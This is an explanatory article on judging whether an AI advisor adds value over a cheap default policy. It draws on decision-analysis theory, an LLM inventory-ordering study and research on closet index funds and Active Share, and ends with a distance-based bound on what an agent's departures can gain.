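# Measuring Whether an AI Advisor Adds Value Beyond a Default Policy

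## What would it mean for an AI advisor to add value?

An AI advisor is software, now usually running on a large language model, that recommends decisions to a person or organisation or makes them on their behalf. Companies use AI advisors to order stock, place trades, forecast events and write software. An advisor adds value when it improves its user's outcomes over those of a cheaper method by more than the advisor costs. Users can easily overlook the cheaper method because they see what the advisor achieved but not what that method would have achieved. Investors have long had this problem with closet index funds, which charge for active management while holding nearly the same shares as a market index.

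Stock ordering is a small example of the problem. Each week a shopkeeper must decide how much of a product to order. A standard formula can do this for almost nothing. It estimates the average and spread of demand from past sales, sets a target stock level, and orders enough to reach the target, counting goods already on their way. Suppose the shopkeeper now pays for an AI agent that sees the formula's order, can override it, and writes out its reasons either way. If the agent never changes the order, the shopkeeper is paying more for the same orders.

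Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested this arrangement on 1,320 ordering problems, some synthetic and some based on sales records from the clothing chain H&M. They scored each method by its profit as a share of what a seller would earn by meeting all demand with nothing left over. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the agent, the formula alone averaged 0.445, and the agent given the formula's order averaged 0.538.

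Behind that average lie results that point in opposite directions. On problems with a rising trend in demand and predictable delivery times, the agent scored 0.761 and the formula 0.626. Where demand only fluctuated around a fixed level, the agent scored 0.771 and the formula 0.802. The agent could have had the 0.802 by leaving every order alone, so its overrides account for the whole shortfall. Baek and colleagues put it down to patterns that the model found in what was only noise. (There were 48 problems of each kind, so the smaller gap is also the less certain one.)

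### Departures, gains and cost

A few terms make the comparison exact. The principal is the person or organisation that pays for the agent and bears the results of its decisions, here the shopkeeper. The default policy is the cheap rule, model or habit that would have made the decision if the principal had not used the agent, here the formula. Three quantities then settle whether the agent is worth having:

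- The departure rate, *d*, is the share of cases in which the agent's decision differs from the default's.
- The gain on departures, *g*, is the average improvement in outcome, over the default, in the cases where the two differ. It is negative if the departures do harm.
- The extra cost, *c*, is what the agent costs per case beyond the cost of the default. It includes fees and computing, and also delay and the time someone spends reading the advice.

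Where the agent only advises, the decision that counts as the agent's is the one the principal finally takes after seeing the advice.

Suppose the agent handles *n* separate decisions and departs from the default in *m* of them. In the remaining cases the agent and the default choose the same action in the same circumstances. The same action has the same outcome, so the agent's contribution there is exactly zero, however well or badly things turn out. All of the benefit therefore comes from the *m* departures, and it adds up to *m* × *g*. Spread over all *n* cases, that is (*m*/*n*) × *g*, or *d* × *g*. The principal pays the extra cost in every case, whether the agent departs or not. Hence:

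net value per case = *d* × *g* − *c*

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases and departs from the default in 50, a departure rate of 0.05. It does $40 better than the default in 30 of those cases and $40 worse in the other 20. The departures gain $1,200 and lose $800, a net gain of $400, so the average gain on departures is $8. The benefit is 0.05 × $8 = $0.40 per case. If the agent costs an extra $0.50 per case, the principal loses $0.10 per case, or $100 in total, even though 60% of the departures did better than the default.

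The break-even gain is the gain on departures at which the agent's net value is zero. It equals *c*/*d*, which in the example is 0.50/0.05 = 10. At the same cost, an agent that departs in one case in five needs a gain of only 2.5, and an agent that departs in one case in a hundred needs 50. An agent that rarely departs can therefore still add value, but only if its few departures bring large gains. A small change in outcomes can also decide whether an agent is worth its cost. If two of the 20 bad departures in the example had gone well, the benefit would have been 0.56 per case, which is more than the cost of 0.50.

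The identity holds for single decisions but can fail in a sequence. This week's order changes next week's starting stock, so a week in which the order matches the formula's may still be affected by an earlier override. The identity also requires gains and costs to be in the same unit. The scores used by Baek and colleagues, for instance, include sales margins and the cost of holding stock but not the price of running the model, so they are evidence about the benefit but don't establish the net value. Baek and colleagues also set negative scores to zero to keep a few disasters from dominating the average, so an override that turned a small loss into a large one would not change the scores.

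### The value of information

The idea behind the identity is older than AI advice. Decision analysts worked it out around 1960 for a manager who can pay for a test or a survey before choosing. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, start from the act the manager would choose without the test, *a′*. If the test gives result *z*, the manager chooses whichever act now looks best, *a_z*. The value of the result is the difference in expected utility between the two acts, with both judged in the light of the result:

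value of *z* = E[*u*(*a_z*) | *z*] − E[*u*(*a′*) | *z*]

If the result doesn't change the choice, its value is zero. Averaging the value over all possible results gives the expected value of the information, and subtracting the cost of the test gives what Raiffa and Schlaifer call the expected net gain of sampling. In the terms of the identity, the act *a′* is the default, the chance of a result that changes the act is the departure rate, and the average value of such results is the gain on departures.

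So advice has value for a decision only if some possible message would change the choice. In one of Raiffa and Schlaifer's examples, a clinic director must choose between an old drug and a new one with side effects, and would switch only if the new drug's cure rate were higher by a certain margin. A trial too small for any result to make the director switch has no value for this choice, even if it teaches the clinic something about the drug.

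In Raiffa and Schlaifer's scheme, no test result can have negative value, because the manager weighs each one correctly and can always stay with *a′*. A principal who hands the decision to an AI agent, or trusts its advice more than it deserves, lacks this protection, so the gain on departures can be negative.

An advisor must change the choice to add value, but the amount of change is a poor guide to the amount of value. A 1966 paper by Howard, reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), shows this with a sealed bid for a contract. The company's cost of doing the work is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. With no further information, the company should bid 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost before bidding would raise the expected profit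 to 28/96, while learning the lowest rival bid instead would raise it to 54/96.

Learning either the cost or the rival's bid would change the company's bid in practically every case, so the departure rate is about 1 for both. Yet knowing the rival's bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost. Howard's explanation is that a company that knows the rival's bid can decide whether it wins the contract. These values are upper limits because they assume perfect information, so a cost accountant who charges more than 1/96 cannot be worth hiring for this bid. Learning both facts is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, so an advisor's value depends partly on what the principal already knows.

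### Four kinds of agent

An agent's record against a default can come about in four ways.

- No departure. The agent repeats the default, *d* is zero, and the principal loses exactly the extra cost.
- Harmful departure. The agent departs and on average does worse than the default, as the stock-ordering agent did under steady demand. The principal pays for the agent and then pays again in worse outcomes.
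- Random departure. The agent departs, but its choices have no connection with which option would do better in the case at hand.
- Useful departure. The agent tends to depart where the default is wrong and to choose something better. Even then it pays only if the gain exceeds *c*/*d*.

A harmful departure from the default can look like a success if the principal compares the agent with something weaker than that default. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), language-model agents searched a landscape for the spots with the highest payoff. In their ordinary configuration, they finished with payoffs of 84 to 91, about twice what random search achieved (39 to 47), while two simple Bayesian search rules reached 97 to 100. Switching to these agents would help a principal who searches at random a lot, but would hurt one who already uses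 either Bayesian rule.

Random departures are harder to recognise because their average gain can be positive or negative. They usually do harm when the default is good, but when it is poor, almost any change is an improvement, so even an agent that picks alternatives blindly will show a positive gain. Luck can also produce a positive gain. In the worked example, 30 of 50 departures went well. If each departure had been a coin toss between winning 40 and losing 40, a result at least that good would happen about one time in ten.

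Human forecasters offer a rough parallel. Baek and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Fildes and colleagues of demand forecasts at four supply-chain companies. Small manual adjustments to the algorithm's forecast tended to reduce accuracy, while larger ones tended to improve it. Plausibly, people make small changes out of habit and large ones when they have information the algorithm lacks.

### Accuracy, satisfaction and good reasons

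Neither accuracy, user satisfaction, nor the quality of explanations distinguishes the four kinds of agent, although buyers often judge an advisor by these measures.

Accuracy mixes the cases where the agent made a difference with the many more cases where it made none. Suppose that in the worked example each decision is simply right or wrong, and that the agent and the default are both right in 855 of the 950 cases where they agree. The agent is then right 88.5% of the time and the default 87.5%. A pure copy of the default would also score 87.5%, despite adding nothing. Accuracy also weights every case equally. If the 30 good departures had gained 10 each and the 20 bad ones had still lost 40 each, the agent would still be more accurate than the default, but its gain on departures would fall to −10.

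An advisor can also score highly by telling the principal things they already knew. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value of an AI system's information on its own from its marginal value, which is how much it adds to what a particular person knows. The same system may be useful to a novice but add almost nothing for an expert, and its accuracy may improve only on tasks the expert could already do.

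Good information may also go unused in the decision. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports an experiment in which an AI's predictions held about 65% of the information value available for the task. People deciding alone captured about 15%, and people who saw the predictions captured about 30%. The principal benefits from that 30%, so a test of the AI's predictions alone would have made the benefit look more than twice as large as it was.

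User satisfaction is a poor measure of added value because users see only one outcome per case and judge the advisor by it. If the default is good, an advisor that copies it will produce good outcomes and satisfied users, who will have no reason to notice that they would have done just as well without the advisor.

Explanations don't show that an advisor adds value either, because the agent can write one for any decision. The stock-ordering agent gave a step-by-step rationale with every order, including the overrides that lost money under steady demand. Baek and colleagues also ran a classroom experiment in which 69 people played the ordering game. Players who saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons averaged 0.534, against 0.466 for players who saw only the formula's order. This is good evidence that the advice helped, but it doesn't show whether the reasons contributed, because players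 saw them together with the recommendation.

### When agreement is correct

An agent that agrees with the default may be doing its job perfectly. When demand was steady, the formula's order was hard to improve on, and the agent could have done no better than to repeat it. The shopkeeper would then have had reason to stop paying for the agent, but not to fault its judgment. Pushing the agent to justify its fee by disagreeing more often would make matters worse, because each departure from a good default is more likely to hurt than help.

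An advisor can also be wrong to agree with the default. In one of the classroom problems, some deliveries never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock in transit and so ordered too little. The agent sometimes missed this and left the low orders unchanged, while many players raised them. The agent's agreement looked the same here as it would have under steady demand, but whether it was right depended on how good the default was in that situation.

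An agent that has never departed from the default might still do so in the future. A smoke alarm that has been silent for years may still be worth its price, because its value depends on the warnings it could give as well as those it has given. However, if an agent has agreed with the default in 1,000 independent cases, its departure rate under the same conditions is probably below 0.3%. At an extra cost of 0.50 per case, its departures would have to gain at least 167 each on average to justify the expense.

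A principal may be able to avoid paying the agent to agree with the default by using it only where a departure is likely to help. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) tested a system that gave advice only when it was likely to help the person deciding, and found that people made better decisions this way than when they received advice in every case. Their result is about decision quality, but selective use also saves money. If the principal in the worked example could pick out 100 cases that included all 50 departures, the agent would cost 50 instead of 500, and the loss of 100 would become a profit of 350, minus the cost of picking out the cases.

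## What did research on closet index funds find?

The manager of an actively managed fund picks shares to try to beat a benchmark, usually a stock-market index. An index fund just holds the index, for a much lower fee, so it is the investor's default policy.

Investors suspected that many active funds were closet index funds, or closet indexers, long before anyone could measure this well. In *Do Mutual Fund Investors Get What They Pay For?*, Cremers and Curtis credit Jack Bogle, the founder of the index-fund company Vanguard, with popularising the complaint. Funds are easier to study than most advisors because American law requires them to publish their holdings every quarter. Anyone who also has the list of shares in the index can see exactly where a fund differs from it.

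### Active Share

The standard measure of departure comes from Cremers and Petajisto (2007), in *How Active Is Your Fund Manager?*, a draft that two finance researchers at Yale completed in October 2007. They take the weight of each share in the fund (its percentage of the fund's value), *f_i*, and its weight in the benchmark, *b_i*, and define:

Active Share = ½ × Σ |*f_i* − *b_i*|

The sum covers every stock that either portfolio holds. Both sets of weights add up to 100%, so each percentage point the manager adds to one stock must come out of another. The formula halves the sum because it would otherwise count that move twice. A fund that neither borrows nor bets on falling prices has an Active Share between 0% (identical to the index) and 100% (no overlap with it).

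Cremers and Petajisto give the example of a manager who starts with $100 million spread across the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. The manager likes only half of the shares, so sells the other half for $50 million and puts the money into the rest. The fund is then 50 percentage points underweight in the shares it sold and 50 points overweight in those it kept. Active Share is half the sum of these differences, or 50%. If the manager keeps only 50 of the 500 shares, and those make up a tenth of the index by value, the differences are 90 points each and the Active Share is 90%. Keeping 10 shares from an index of 100 would give the same figure if they also made up a tenth of its value.

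Any such portfolio equals the index plus a set of overweights and an equally large set of underweights. The fund's return relative to the index can come only from those positions:

fund return − index return = Active Share × (*r_over* − *r_under*)

Here *r_over* is the average return on the overweighted shares and *r_under* the average return on the underweighted ones, each share counting in proportion to the size of the position. In the 50% example, suppose the shares the manager kept return 8% and the ones sold return 4%. The index returns 6% and the fund 8%, and the difference of 2 points is half of the 4-point gap. The equation has the same form as *d* × *g* in the previous section, with Active Share as the amount of departure and the gap as the gain on it. (The formula carries over to an AI agent's decisions with some changes.)

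### Why researchers add tracking error

Before Active Share, fund managers mostly measured activity by tracking error, the standard deviation of the difference between the fund's return and the benchmark's:

tracking error = standard deviation of (*R_fund* − *R_index*)

Cremers and Petajisto use a variant of tracking error. They regress the fund's return on the index's, both measured above the risk-free rate, and take the standard deviation of the residuals. Always keeping 10% of a fund's money in cash doesn't add to its tracking error under this variant, but does under the plain definition.

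Tracking error depends heavily on whether a fund's bets move together. For example, a manager might spread overweights worth 90% of the fund equally over 50 shares, each with a standard deviation of returns of 30% a year. If the shares move independently, most of their ups and downs cancel, and the overweights contribute 0.9 × 30% / √50, or about 3.8%, to tracking error, ignoring the underweights. If all 50 belong to one industry and move as one, they contribute 27%, even though Active Share is the same.

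A fund can have a high Active Share and a low tracking error. *Active Share and Mutual Fund Performance* (Petajisto, 2013) describes a manager who picks one company from each of 50 industries, where each industry has 20 companies, and gives each industry the same weight as in the index. Active Share is about 95%, but tracking error is low because the fund makes no bet on any industry. A manager who bets on whole industries or on the direction of the market (factor bets) can produce a high tracking error with holdings that differ fairly modestly from the index.

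Using both measures separates the types, as these funds from Petajisto's data for 2009 illustrate:

| Type | Example | Active Share | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified stock picker | FMI Large Cap | 95% | 5.4% |
| Concentrated stock picker | Sequoia | 97% | 14.1% |
| Factor bettor | GMO Quality | 65% | 12.9% |
| Closet indexer | RiverSource Disciplined Equity | 44% | 3.1% |
| Index fund | Vanguard 500 | about 0% | about 0% |

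FMI Large Cap's tracking error was much closer to RiverSource's than to Sequoia's. But FMI held only 24 companies, while RiverSource held 276, more than half of those in its benchmark.

The usual cut-off for a closet indexer is an Active Share of 60%. Over any period, about half of an index by value beats the index and half trails it. A fund with an Active Share below 50% overlaps with more than half of the index, so it must hold some shares that its manager has no reason to expect to beat the index. Cremers and Curtis admit that setting the cut-off at 60% rather than 50% is a matter of judgment. Almost all funds with an Active Share below 20% are openly index funds.

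### Returns and fees, 1980 to 2009

Cremers and Petajisto applied the two measures to 2,647 American stock funds between 1980 and 2003. They compared each fund's holdings with those of 19 indexes and used the index that produced the lowest Active Share as its benchmark, because a fund's own choice of benchmark can be misleading. They measured performance only from 1990 to 2003 because nearly all funds had been very active in the 1980s. Each month they sorted the active funds into fifths by Active Share, divided each fifth into fifths by tracking error, and then compared the funds' returns with those of their benchmarks.

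They calculated returns in two ways. The return before costs is what the published holdings would have earned. The return after costs is what investors received once the fund had paid its fees and trading costs. They also ran the results through a four-factor model, a regression that removes exposure to the market, to small companies, to cheap "value" companies and to recent winners. What remains is alpha. In percent per year, the 2007 draft gives:

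| | Highest fifth by Active Share | Lowest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Before costs, against the benchmark | +2.40 | +0.11 |
| Before costs, four-factor alpha | +1.51 | −0.63 |
| After costs, against the benchmark | +1.13 | −1.42 |
| After costs, four-factor alpha | +1.15 | −1.83 |

The after-cost gap between the two groups is 2.55 points against the benchmark and 2.98 points in alpha. The t-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) are 3.47 and 4.51, above the usual threshold of about 2, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that the most active funds beat the index after costs is weaker, with t-statistics of 1.60 and 1.86. Tracking error alone did not predict returns.

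Closet indexing also grew quickly. In the draft's figures, funds with an Active Share below 60% held 1.5% of assets in 1980 and 44.8% in 2003. Some of that increase came from funds that openly track an index. But active funds with an Active Share between 20% and 60% went from almost nothing in the 1980s to about 30% of assets in 2003.

Closet index funds charged fees closer to those of the most active funds than to those of index funds. In 2002, index funds charged an average of 0.47% a year, the most active funds charged 1.42%, and active funds with an Active Share of only 30% to 40% charged about 1.08%. Investors could not have recognised closet indexers by their trading, because these funds traded about as much as other active funds. Cremers and Petajisto suggest that this trading, perhaps unintentionally, hid how passive the portfolios were.

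All of these figures come from the 2007 draft. *How Active Is Your Fund Manager?* (Cremers and Petajisto, 2009), the version published in the *Review of Financial Studies*, has the same main conclusions. The funds with the highest Active Share beat their benchmarks before and after expenses, and the active funds with the lowest Active Share fell short of theirs.

Petajisto's 2013 article extended the data to the end of 2009 and sorted the active funds into five types. Their average returns relative to the benchmark from 1990 to 2009, in percent per year, were:

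| Type | Before costs | After costs |
|---|---|---|
| Stock pickers | +2.61 | +1.26 |
| Concentrated | +1.64 | −0.25 |
| Factor bets | +0.06 | −1.28 |
| Moderately active | +0.82 | −0.52 |
| Closet indexers | +0.44 | −0.91 |
| All active funds | +0.96 | −0.41 |

Closet indexers trailed their benchmarks by a little less than their average fee of 1.05%, about what one would expect from an index portfolio that charges an active fund's fee. Factor bettors did worse. They departed from the index in ways that greatly affected their returns, and their investors would have been better off if they had stayed closer to it. Petajisto estimated that closet indexers held about a third of all share-fund assets at the end of 2009.

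Fidelity Magellan shows how a single fund can change type. Its Active Share was at times above 90% under Peter Lynch, who ran it from 1977 to 1990 and became famous for beating the market. Robert Stansky took over in June 1996. Within two years Active Share had dropped by more than 30 points to 40%, and it later settled at 33% to 35%. Stansky denied that Magellan was a closet indexer. According to Cremers and Curtis, $100 invested in the fund at the start of 1996 grew to $187 by mid-2005, compared with $214 for the S&P 500 without expenses. That is a shortfall of about 1.3% a year, slightly more than the fund's fees.

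Stansky's successor, Harry Lange, raised Active Share again, to as high as 80%. By June 2008 he was 6% ahead of the index after fees, but he suffered heavy losses that autumn. Investors were again getting the active management they paid for, but this did not guarantee a better result.

### Was it skill or the benchmark?

In *Deactivating Active Share* (2016), Frazzini, Friedman and Pomorski of the investment firm AQR used the same sample as the earlier studies to challenge the performance finding. They pointed out that funds with a high Active Share mostly have small-company benchmarks, while funds with a low one mostly have large-company benchmarks. The small-company indexes had lower alphas in the years studied. A fund looks better when measured against a weak benchmark, so sorting funds by Active Share could produce a performance gap even if all the managers were equally skilled.

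In the 2007 draft, the most active funds beat the least active by 2.98 points of alpha, measured after subtracting the benchmark. But the benchmarks of the most active funds had alphas 2.75 points lower than those of the least active, so the funds' own alphas differed by only 0.23 points. Frazzini and colleagues found the same pattern over 1990 to 2009, with a significant difference between the benchmarks' alphas but not between the funds'.

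Whether that overturns the original result depends on whether one should subtract the benchmark, and Cremers and Petajisto had already argued in the draft that one should. From 1990 to 2003, the S&P 500 had a four-factor alpha of 1.08% a year, and the Russell 2000, an index of small companies, had −2.73%. Since tracking an index takes no skill, they concluded that the four-factor model misjudges the indexes and that subtracting the benchmark corrects the error. An investor who wants small companies can also buy the small-company index cheaply, so that index is the real alternative. Without the four-factor adjustment, the benchmarks' returns did not differ significantly between the fifths, but the funds' returns relative to those benchmarks still did.

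A cleaner test is to compare funds that have the same benchmark. When Frazzini and colleagues did this, stock pickers still did better than closet indexers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Within individual benchmarks, higher Active Share was as likely to be associated with worse returns as with better ones. Petajisto had run a coarser version in 2013, ranking funds separately according to whether they invested in large, medium or small companies. Stock pickers then beat their benchmarks by 0.89% a year after fees, compared with 1.26% when all funds were ranked together, and still did significantly better than closet indexers. So some of the original premium seems to have come from the mix of benchmarks. It is hard to say how much of the rest was skill, because splitting the funds by benchmark leaves fewer in each comparison, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

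The critics also saw no good theoretical reason for Active Share to predict returns. It measures how much active risk a manager takes, and taking more risk doesn't make the manager's choices better. Active investors can beat the market only if other active investors trail it, so very active investors cannot all beat it. In principle, even a portfolio close to the index could beat it by a wide margin.

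By the return equation, a fund with an Active Share of 10% can beat its index by 5 percentage points only if the shares it overweights return 50 points more than those it underweights. With an Active Share of 90%, a gap of 5.6 points is enough. A low Active Share is therefore good evidence that a fund won't beat its index by much, but a fund with a high one can trail its index as easily as beat it. Cremers and Petajisto call some Active Share necessary but not sufficient for beating the benchmark.

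Petajisto published a short reply to the critics, *Author Response to "Deactivating Active Share"* (2016), and Cremers also disputed their reading. Both sides had money at stake. The journal noted that the AQR team might have a commercial interest in the subject, and Cremers has disclosed consulting work for investment firms that offer funds with a high Active Share. Cremers and Curtis use one of AQR's funds as a plausible example of a closet indexer. The fund has an Active Share of 49% against the benchmark they consider most suitable.

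### The premium since 2010

Newer data count against using Active Share to pick good funds. Powell, in *High active share funds are now the worst performers*, reports on *Passive Flows, Active Woes* (2026), a paper by Hannah Unterberg of the University of California, Irvine. Before 2010, the most active fifth of American share funds beat the least active fifth by 0.85 points of alpha a year before fees, with a t-statistic of only 1.16. From 2010 to 2024, the most active fifth trailed by 1.11 points a year before fees and 1.51 after. The after-fee gap is significant at the 5% level, but the before-fee gap is significant only at the 10% level. The reversal also appears when Unterberg compares funds that have the same benchmark, so the AQR objection does not explain it.

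Unterberg attributes the link between high Active Share and low returns to investors moving money from active funds into index funds. To pay departing investors, an active manager sells some of everything in the fund, which pushes down the prices of the shares that active managers favour. Index funds use the incoming money to buy every share in proportion to its index weight. These flows hurt a fund more the further it is from the index. When Unterberg adds a measure of them to the analysis, the link is no longer significant, according to Morningstar's *How passive investing is driving the decline of active fund alpha*.

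If that is right, the managers may be choosing as well as before while other people's trades lower their returns. Before 2010, a high Active Share went with favourable flows, which could have raised returns instead. A long record of successful departures from the index can therefore be partly due to demand rather than good choices. Investors still bore the losses. From 2010 to 2024, the most active funds had an alpha of −2.41% a year after fees, against −0.90% for the least active.

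### What investors pay for the active part

The two sides do agree that Active Share helps in judging fees. Frazzini and colleagues say that a fund's fees should be in line with its active risk, and recommend using Active Share alongside tracking error and measures of concentration to judge this. The University of Notre Dame's *Active Share*, a website about Cremers's research, likewise says that the measure shows how much a fund differs from its benchmark, not skill.

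The simplest calculation divides the fee by Active Share. Petajisto's example is a fund that charges 1.5% a year and has an Active Share of 33%. Two thirds of the portfolio matches the index, so the investor pays the equivalent of 4.5% a year on the third that differs from it.

That slightly overstates the price, since the index part would cost something elsewhere too. Cremers and Curtis therefore first subtract what an index fund would charge for it:

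Active Fee = (expense ratio − (1 − Active Share) × index fund fee) / Active Share

Cremers and Curtis apply this to Magellan at the end of 2001, when it charged 0.75%, had an Active Share of 34%, and competed with an index fund that charged 0.13%. An investor with $10,000 in Magellan paid $75 a year. Of the $10,000, $6,600 was in effect invested in the index, which would have cost $8.58 in the index fund. The remaining $66.42 paid for active management of $3,400, or 1.95%. Magellan's fee looked low next to the average active fund's, but for the actively managed part, its investors were paying close to the 2% of assets that hedge funds typically charge. They found many funds above that level.

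The break-even gain from the previous section is nearly the same. Magellan cost 0.62% more than the index fund, and 0.62 / 0.34 is 1.82, so its overweighted shares had to return 1.82 points a year more than its underweighted ones before the investor gained anything. The 1.95 figure is higher because it includes the 0.13% that the index fund would also have charged on the active part. A fund with the same fees and an Active Share of 90% would have needed only 0.69 points.

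A low Active Share is not a fault in itself, since an investor might reasonably want most of their money in the index. But they can get the same overall mix by putting two thirds in an index fund and one third in a very active fund, and then they pay the active fee on only that third.

### Benchmarks that flatter a fund

All of these measures depend on the benchmark, and managers have some freedom to choose one that suits them. Citywire's *Benchmark bandits! How some funds game active share* (2018) describes the familiar case of a manager who boasts of beating the S&P 500 when the fund has merely held more small companies than the index does. If small companies have a good decade, the fund can beat the index even if its manager didn't pick shares well.

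Cremers, Fulkerson and Riley (2022) looked for funds whose holdings fit another index better than the one in their prospectus. According to the summary of their paper in the University of Notre Dame's *Academic Research*, these funds tend to be riskier than their official benchmark suggests. On average, they beat that benchmark, before any further adjustment for risk, but did worse than the index that best fit their holdings. Whether they appeared to succeed therefore depended on which index they were compared with.

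A poorly matched benchmark also inflates Active Share. A fund that holds exactly the Russell 2000 makes no active decisions, but its Active Share would be near 100% against the S&P 500, which contains hardly any of the same stocks. Cremers and Petajisto avoided this by using whichever index gave the lowest figure. Petajisto later preferred the benchmark in the prospectus, reasoning that the manager has publicly promised to beat it. He then used the four-factor model to remove the remaining exposure.

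Investors do not reliably notice when a fund's benchmark does not match its style. Cremers and Curtis cite a 2009 study by Berk Sensoy, who found that more than a third of active American share funds used a benchmark that was not the best match for their style. Investors still put more money into funds that beat these benchmarks.

### Value extracted and value left to investors

Returns after fees show how well investors did, but they are a poor measure of the manager's skill. The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen distinguish between the value a manager extracts from the market and the value left to investors. They calculate the first by multiplying the fund's return over its benchmark, before fees, by the size of the fund. The second is what remains after the manager's fee.

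Multiplying Petajisto's averages gives only a rough idea of how far apart the two can be, because returns and fund sizes vary within each group. The average stock picker managed $430 million and beat the benchmark by 1.26% after a fee of 1.41%, or by 2.67% before the fee. It therefore extracted about $11.5 million per year, of which the fund company took $6.1 million and investors kept $5.4 million. The average closet indexer managed about $2 billion and beat its benchmark by 0.14% before a fee of 1.05%. It extracted about $2.8 million per year and charged $21.1 million, leaving its investors $18.3 million behind the benchmark.

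A skilled manager can also leave investors with no more than the benchmark return. If a $10 billion fund beats its benchmark by 1% before fees and charges 1%, the manager has extracted $100 million and the fund company keeps it all. A theory that Berk and Richard Green published in 2004 predicts something like this. In their theory, good managers attract money until they run out of good ideas for it, and then put the rest in the index. A large closet indexer might therefore be a skilled manager who has more money than they can invest well.

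Cremers and Petajisto tested this part of the theory, which, taken strictly, predicts that a successful fund will put every additional dollar in the index. They found that for large-company funds with up to about $1 billion, the Active Share of an additional dollar was about 70%, roughly the same as for the rest of the fund. It fell to about 50% only in the largest funds. Managers who receive new money seem mostly to buy more of what they already have. Magellan doesn't fit the theory well either, since its assets grew from $20 billion to $55 billion under Stansky's predecessor, Jeffrey Vinik, while its Active Share rose from 62% to 76%.

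### What regulators and courts have done

U.S. regulators have discussed closet indexing more than they have acted against it. Brian Cartwright, then general counsel of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said in a 2007 speech that some investors were getting what looked like "an over-priced index fund". About eight years later, Cremers and Curtis complained that the SEC had not followed up, and they found only a handful of lawsuits that mentioned closet indexing.

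Cremers and Curtis propose two ways to sue under existing law. One is to argue that a prospectus promising active management is a false statement under the Securities Act if the fund persistently holds the index. The other is to use the Investment Company Act's ban on excessive fees, with the Active Fee as evidence of what investors really pay. Either would probably succeed only in the worst cases, because no law defines how close to the index is too close. They therefore also want the SEC to make funds disclose their Active Share and Active Fee. Magellan's prospectus shows why this might help. It described the fund's strategy in practically the same way in 2002 and 2007, even though Lange had made the fund far more active in between.

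Closet indexing was more common in Europe than in the United States, and European authorities took it more seriously. Cremers and Curtis report that closet indexers held 56% of fund assets in Sweden, 58% in Poland and 44% in Finland, compared with about 10% in the United States. Petajisto's estimate for the United States in 2009 was much higher, so these figures are sensitive to the method used. By 2015, regulators in Sweden, Norway, Denmark and the United Kingdom had announced that they would act. In Sweden, a shareholders' group had brought a class action, and a Supreme Court judge was leading an official inquiry. One Swedish regulator suggested banning the sale of expensive funds with a low Active Share.

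In 2016, the European Securities and Markets Authority screened more than 2,600 funds using Active Share and tracking error. According to Powell, it concluded that 5% to 15% of them could be closet indexers.

In February 2020 Norway's Supreme Court ordered the fund company DNB Asset Management to refund part of the fees that about 180,000 customers had paid for a fund sold as active. In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority fined Henderson Investment Funds £1.9 million in November 2019 because it had cut back the active management of two funds but kept charging retail investors the full price.

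British funds now also use Active Share in their advertising. Powell mentions one that cites its self-imposed minimum of 90% as proof that it is genuinely active. A fund can meet such a target by holding any shares that differ enough from the index, whether or not its manager has a good reason to hold them.

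## How can an agent's departure from a default be measured?

Active Share compares two lists of weights, each adding up to 100%. An AI agent's behaviour in a given situation can also be described by such a list, with a probability for each possible action. A policy is a set of these lists, one for every situation. Let π(*a*|*s*) be the probability that the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, and π₀(*a*|*s*) the probability that the default does.

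Statisticians call half the sum of the absolute differences between two such lists the total variation distance. Active Share is therefore the total variation distance between a fund's weights and its index's. The same calculation gives a distance between an agent and its default in each case, and the average over all cases is:

*D* = average over cases of ½ Σ |π(*a*|*s*) − π₀(*a*|*s*)|

The sum covers every possible action. *D* is 0 if the agent and the default behave identically, and 1 if they share no actions.

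Suppose an online shop uses software to settle complaints about damaged goods. For complaints that come without a photo, the two policies are:

| | Refund | Replacement | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Agent | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Difference | −20 | 0 | +20 |

The distance is ½ × (0.20 + 0 + 0.20), or 0.20, because the agent has moved a fifth of its choices from refunds to refusals. If these complaints make up half of all cases and the two policies are identical in the rest, *D* is 0.10.

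Many policies have one fixed action per case. If both the agent and the default do, the distance is 1 where their actions differ and 0 where they match, so *D* equals the departure rate *d*, the share of cases in which they disagree. *D* also equals *d* if only the default is fixed, like the stock-ordering formula. If both policies involve chance, counting disagreements overstates the distance. In the example, separate draws from the two policies would differ 64% of the time, but two draws from the default alone would differ 54% of the time.

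### A limit on what departures can be worth

The distance puts a ceiling on the agent's gain. Let *q*(*s*,*a*) be the expected outcome of action *a* in situation *s*, and suppose that all outcomes lie within a range of width *R*. The agent's expected gain over the default in that situation is:

gain(*s*) = Σ [π(*a*|*s*) − π₀(*a*|*s*)] × *q*(*s*,*a*)

The differences in brackets add up to zero, because both lists of probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting the same number from every outcome therefore leaves the gain unchanged. If that number is the middle of the range, no outcome is then further than *R*/2 from zero, so the gain cannot be larger than *R*/2 times the sum of the absolute differences. That is *R* times the distance. Averaging over cases gives:

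expected gain per case ≤ *R* × *D*

The agent moves a share *D* of its choices from some actions to others, and each move can improve the outcome by at most the difference in value between the best and worst outcomes. If a settled complaint is worth between $0 and $20 to the shop, the agent can gain an average of at most 0.20 × $20 = $4 per complaint without a photo. If a refund is worth $8 and a refusal $15, the agent gains an average of 0.20 × $7 = $1.40. The same limit applies to losses.

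The bound is most useful for small, frequent decisions. With *R* at $20 and *D* at 0.02, an agent can gain at most $0.40 per case, so one that costs an extra $0.50 per case loses money however good its judgment is. The shop can find this out by logging the agent's and the default's decisions for a few weeks, before anyone knows how the complaints turned out.

The bound is of little use when the stakes are large. If each of a lender's decisions can make a difference of $100,000, the same *D* gives a ceiling of $2,000 per case, which rules out almost no agent.

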